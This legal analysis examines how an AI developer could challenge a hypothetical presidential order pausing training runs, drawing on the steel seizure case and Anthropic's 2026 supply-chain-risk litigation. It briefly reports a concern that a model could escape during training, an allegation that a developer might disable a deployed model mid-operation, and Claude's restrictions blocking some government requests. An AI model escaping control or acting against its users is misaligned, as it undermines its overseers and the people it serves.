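Prost's decision now governs most large takings claims against the federal government, because the Federal Circuit hears the appeals. But Dyk makes a strong case from the older decisions, and the Supreme Court could still adopt his view.

Even under Prost's test, the result depends on the legal authority the President cites for the order. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce enforced Order 1 under the Defense Production Act, honestly believing that the power to "allocate" facilities includes leaving them idle. A court might reject that reading, but the Secretary would still have been trying to carry out an act of Congress, as the CDC was. The developer could then argue that the pause was a taking. If the President cited only his inherent power, there would be no act of Congress to carry out, and the developer's claim might fail at the first question.

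The steel companies could have failed at the same point, because Frankfurter had concluded that Congress in 1947 effectively told the President not to seize plants, and Prost's test excludes acts that defy Congress's clearly expressed wishes. A president who ignored a future statute on dangerous models would create the same problem for developers. A clearer violation would make it easier for them to stop him but harder to win compensation for the time before he stopped.

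The developer would also have to prove most of its case without *Darby*. The ban in *Darby* forced landlords to let people live in their buildings, and the landlords expressly gave up any claim that it was a taking merely because it regulated them. Order 1 puts nobody in the developer's data center, so the developer would have to rely on the kind of claim the landlords gave up.

Congress could remove the problem by promising compensation in advance or paying it afterward. The gold companies asked Congress for payment for years. Their supporters introduced the first bill in 1945, and several more followed without passing. The companies argued that the 1952 law had granted them the money, but the Supreme Court read it as giving them only more time to sue.

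## Challenging a pause order in court

A developer that sues for compensation may wait years for a ruling, as the gold mining companies did. Under Order 1, a developer mainly wants to restart its training run, so it needs a judge to block the order before the 90 days are over. Its chances depend partly on procedural rules, which favor a president who cites a statute, even a poorly fitting one, over one who cites none.

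### Suing the officer who carries out the order

The steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer rather than President Truman. Courts have avoided giving orders to presidents since 1867, when the Supreme Court refused to stop Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts. But they will give orders to a cabinet secretary, and that is usually enough, because a president needs officials to carry out an order.

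Judges disagreed about this in April 1952. The day after the seizure, Judge Alexander Holtzoff heard the companies' first request and refused to restrain Sawyer, partly because he thought doing so would in substance restrain the President. Three weeks later, Judge David Pine disagreed and issued an injunction, which the Supreme Court upheld.

To challenge Order 1, the developer would sue the Secretary of Commerce or whichever other official was responsible for enforcing the threshold. If the order named no enforcer, the developer could sue the Attorney General and any other official likely to enforce it.

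### What the developer can claim

The steel companies claimed that an official was acting without legal authority, or *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"). If Order 1 cites no statute, a court hearing the same claim would have to decide only whether the Constitution itself lets the President stop a private training run.

The APA lets a developer challenge the government's reasons as well as its authority, and the offshore wind companies won that way. But in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the APA does not apply to the President. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census and objected to how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The APA covers each "agency," and its definition of that term does not mention the President. The Court said Congress would have to include him expressly, out of respect for the separation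 of powers. It also refused to review the Secretary of Commerce's census report, because the report had no legal effect until the President acted on it.

The White House could use this ruling by having the President personally choose the compute threshold and write the findings that support it. The Secretary would then have little left to decide, and the government would argue that nobody subject to the APA had made the decision. The developer would answer that the Secretary's enforcement notice is itself an agency action with immediate consequences.

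The developer may also claim that the order violates its own constitutional rights. Besides the Fourth and Fifth Amendment claims about property, it could argue that the government denied it due process by acting without notice or a hearing. That claim is weak against Order 1, because the government does not owe each company a hearing before it adopts a general rule. It is stronger against Order 2, which names one developer's model. If Order 2 followed a public quarrel, the developer could also claim retaliation for its speech.

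### How citing a statute helps the President

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush approved a list of military bases to close, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued, arguing that officials had not followed the base-closing statute. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), explaining that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The steel case was different because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute supported him, so he could rely only on the Constitution. The Court added that when a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, judges will not review how he used it.

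The claim a developer can bring against Order 1 depends on the authority the president cites. If he cites only his constitutional powers, the developer can bring the same claim the steel companies did. If he cites the Export Control Reform Act, which barely applies to domestic training, the developer has to show that the president misread the statute, and the government will argue that this is not a constitutional claim.

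The second version also rules out most of the developer's APA case. Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A judge can still hear a constitutional claim, or a claim that officials clearly went beyond the statute, which is how Legion attacked the June 2026 directive. The developer probably could not win by showing that the Commerce Department had explained its decision badly. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that claims that an agency exceeded its authority rarely succeed where Congress has limited ordinary judicial review. The challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition.

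Under these rules, citing a statute does not always protect an order from review. In the 2026 tariff case, the Supreme Court decided for itself that the emergency powers act did not authorize tariffs. The D.C. Circuit also rejected a broad reading of *Dalton* when it struck down Clinton's order on replacing strikers, finding it untenable that a president could escape review simply by claiming to act under the Procurement Act. A developer can therefore still argue that the cited statute gives the President no power to halt training. A challenge is much less likely to succeed if the statute does give that power and the dispute is over how the President used it.

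### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk are the best recent evidence of how these rules work for an AI developer. The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude by February 27, 2026. That day, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with the company.

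Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue twice. A company can normally sue federal officials either in Washington or in its home district, and on March 9 Anthropic filed a broad lawsuit in San Francisco. But the second statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security, requires challenges to be filed directly in the appeals court in Washington within 60 days and bars other courts from hearing them. Anthropic also filed there on March 9. Anthropic (2026) explained the two filings in its appeals brief.

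Anthropic raised five claims in San Francisco, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on four of the five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it due process, and violated the procurement statute and the APA.

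The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Its author, Emil Michael, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on March 2, but on March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found no specific risk that the measures would avert.

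The claim that failed was Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, which was also the claim most like the steel companies'. Lin quoted the steel case for the rule but held, citing *Dalton*, that passing references to procurement statutes and to Congress's power over spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A developer facing Order 1 should do better, because Trump was telling federal agencies which software to use, and a president has far more say over that than over a private company's training runs. The developer would still be unwise to argue the claim only in passing.

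Lin's ruling also helps a developer get around *Franklin*, because it shows that an official who carries out a president's instruction can be liable under the APA even though the President is not. Eight civilian agencies had cut off Anthropic in response to Trump's post and described this as "internal IT housekeeping," but Lin held that their orders were final and violated the APA. That part of the ruling did not cover five other agencies because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

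### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, and upheld it on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

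Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate one. The 2018 law also lets an agency act before giving notice when the need is urgent. Katsas thought the notice and hearing Anthropic received were fair.

But the judges also read similar facts differently. Lin treated the refusals at one health agency as a problem with a commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had worked to fix, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the military operation. She saw retaliation for criticism, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

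Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction was still open in October, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal the August ruling.

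Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A president who stops a private training run is not choosing what the government buys, so the D.C. Circuit's decision supports Order 1 less than it appears to. The decision does show that the government can use a developer's own safety restrictions, and its public statements about what its models might do, as evidence.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

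A final ruling takes months, so the developer would ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks an order while the lawsuit continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the developer must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. When the government is the defendant, courts treat the last two requirements as one question.

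Irreparable harm is harm that a later award of money cannot compensate for. In 1952, Black doubted that the steel companies could recover their losses, and he wrote that the damage from a government takeover would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement." Much of that damage would come from what officials might do to wages, customers and trade secrets.

In Order 1, the $5 million a day for computing is easy to measure, but the developer can still call the loss irreparable if it has no reliable way to recover the money from the government. Some courts accept that argument. Lost time is closer to the harm Black described, because nobody can say with confidence how a three-month delay would affect a company whose rivals are a few months behind, or which customers and researchers would have stayed without the delay.

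The government would reply that the developer's American rivals have to stop too, and that Anthropic chose to delay a large training run. The developer would need to answer with evidence from its own schedule, because general statements about a race would probably not persuade a judge.

Proving harm may not be enough to win an injunction. On April 8 the appeals judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but still ruled against it. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy train with sonar despite the possible harm to whales. If officials linked a training run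 to an ongoing war, the developer could be denied an injunction even with the better legal argument.

Lin weighed much the same harm in August and reached the opposite result. Anthropic had unrebutted evidence that restoring the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin also counted the violation of the company's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself. A developer that argues only about statutory authority could not rely on that second ground and would have to show irreparable harm in some other way.

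A judge could also allow the run to continue under conditions. In May 1952 the Supreme Court left Sawyer in possession of the mills while it considered the case, but barred him from changing wages unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge hearing a challenge to Order 1 could similarly let training continue but forbid the developer to release the model. That would address a government's concern about what the public might do with the model, but not a concern that the model could escape or be stolen during training.

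An injunction might protect only the developer that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. It left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency rule for everyone.

### Whether a court can rule within 90 days

| Government action | First rulings on emergency relief | What followed |
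|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | Refused on day 1, granted on day 22 | Stayed the same day; Supreme Court ruling on day 55 |
| Directives against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | Granted on day 27 | Delayed seven days for an appeal; trial court's final ruling on day 181 |
| Designation under the 2018 law, notice received March 4, 2026 | Refused on day 35 | Appeals court ruling on day 205; rehearing request pending in November |
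| Directive on Fable and Mythos, June 12, 2026 | None | Withdrawn on day 18 |
| Order 1 | Depends on the court | Expires on day 90 |

If the courts moved at the pace they did in 1952, the developer would win an injunction after spending $110 million on idle computing. If an appeals court stayed the injunction the same day, as happened to Pine's, the developer would have to wait for the Supreme Court. By a ruling on day 55, it would have spent $275 million, and it could then resume training for the last 35 days of the pause. On the timeline of Lin's March injunction, including its seven-day delay, the developer could resume on day 34, after spending $170 million.

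The steel case went unusually fast. The Supreme Court took it before the appeals court had ruled and heard argument nine days later. Lin's final ruling, which came on day 181, is a better guide to how long a full decision takes. If the President had renewed Order 1 once, both 90-day periods would have ended the day before.

When an order expires, the government can ask the judge to dismiss the lawsuit as moot, meaning that no useful ruling is left to make. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but end too quickly for a full decision. In 2016 the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for a full decision, so a 90-day pause is short enough. The developer would still have to show that it could reasonably expect another pause.

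A president who renews the order supplies that evidence. Renewal also gives the judge more time, and by then both sides have written their arguments. If officials instead drop the order just before a ruling, they must show that they are unlikely to bring it back. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it.

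The wording of the injunction also matters. Pine barred Sawyer from acting under Executive Order 10340, so the injunction might not have covered a new order with another number. Lin granted an injunction as well as canceling the designation, partly because canceling it would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's directive again. Her earlier *Preliminary Injunction Order*, issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, restrained the agencies, their officers and anyone acting with them. A developer could ask for similar terms covering any later order that imposes the same ban on the same legal ground. A judge who had found only that the Secretary's reasons were poor would probably refuse, because the government is entitled to try again with better ones.

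### Why a developer might comply

Companies seldom explain publicly why they did not sue, so observers have to infer their reasons from their circumstances. A developer that expects a pause to end in three weeks, for example, may resume training sooner by negotiating than by suing, and negotiating avoids the risk of setting a bad precedent.

Developers also depend on the government for business. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, a security clearance that took 18 months to obtain, and customers among defense contractors. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for reasons other than a lawsuit, but any developer could see from this how much damage officials can do through decisions unrelated to training runs. Most of those decisions would be hard to challenge individually.

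A lawsuit also exposes information. To prove that a pause causes irreparable harm, a developer has to describe its training schedule and its lead over rivals. A judge can seal some of this, but the government's lawyers will still read it. In Anthropic's case, the government's lawyers used a leaked internal memo in which CEO Dario Amodei criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI.

If the President issued the pause order under the Defense Production Act, the act would protect a developer from damages for anything it did to comply, even if a court later found the order invalid. The developer could use this defense against customers who had paid for a model it could not finish.

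Competition could discourage developers from suing or push them to sue. Order 1 stops every American developer at once, so each may prefer to let a rival pay for the lawsuit and take the blame in Washington. But if an injunction protects only the company that wins it, that company could train while the others could not, and they would probably sue within days. Some developers might also think the pause is wise, or at least prefer pausing alongside their rivals to pausing alone.

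Suing does not always end cooperation. Five weeks after Anthropic filed its lawsuits, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and several agencies were preparing to use the model. In June, however, Anthropic negotiated over Mythos and Fable instead of filing a third lawsuit. It could hope to have its models back within weeks, whereas in March it faced a permanent ban and was resisting a demand to give up limits it considered essential. Order 1 looks more like the June dispute as long as developers believe it will end after 90 days.
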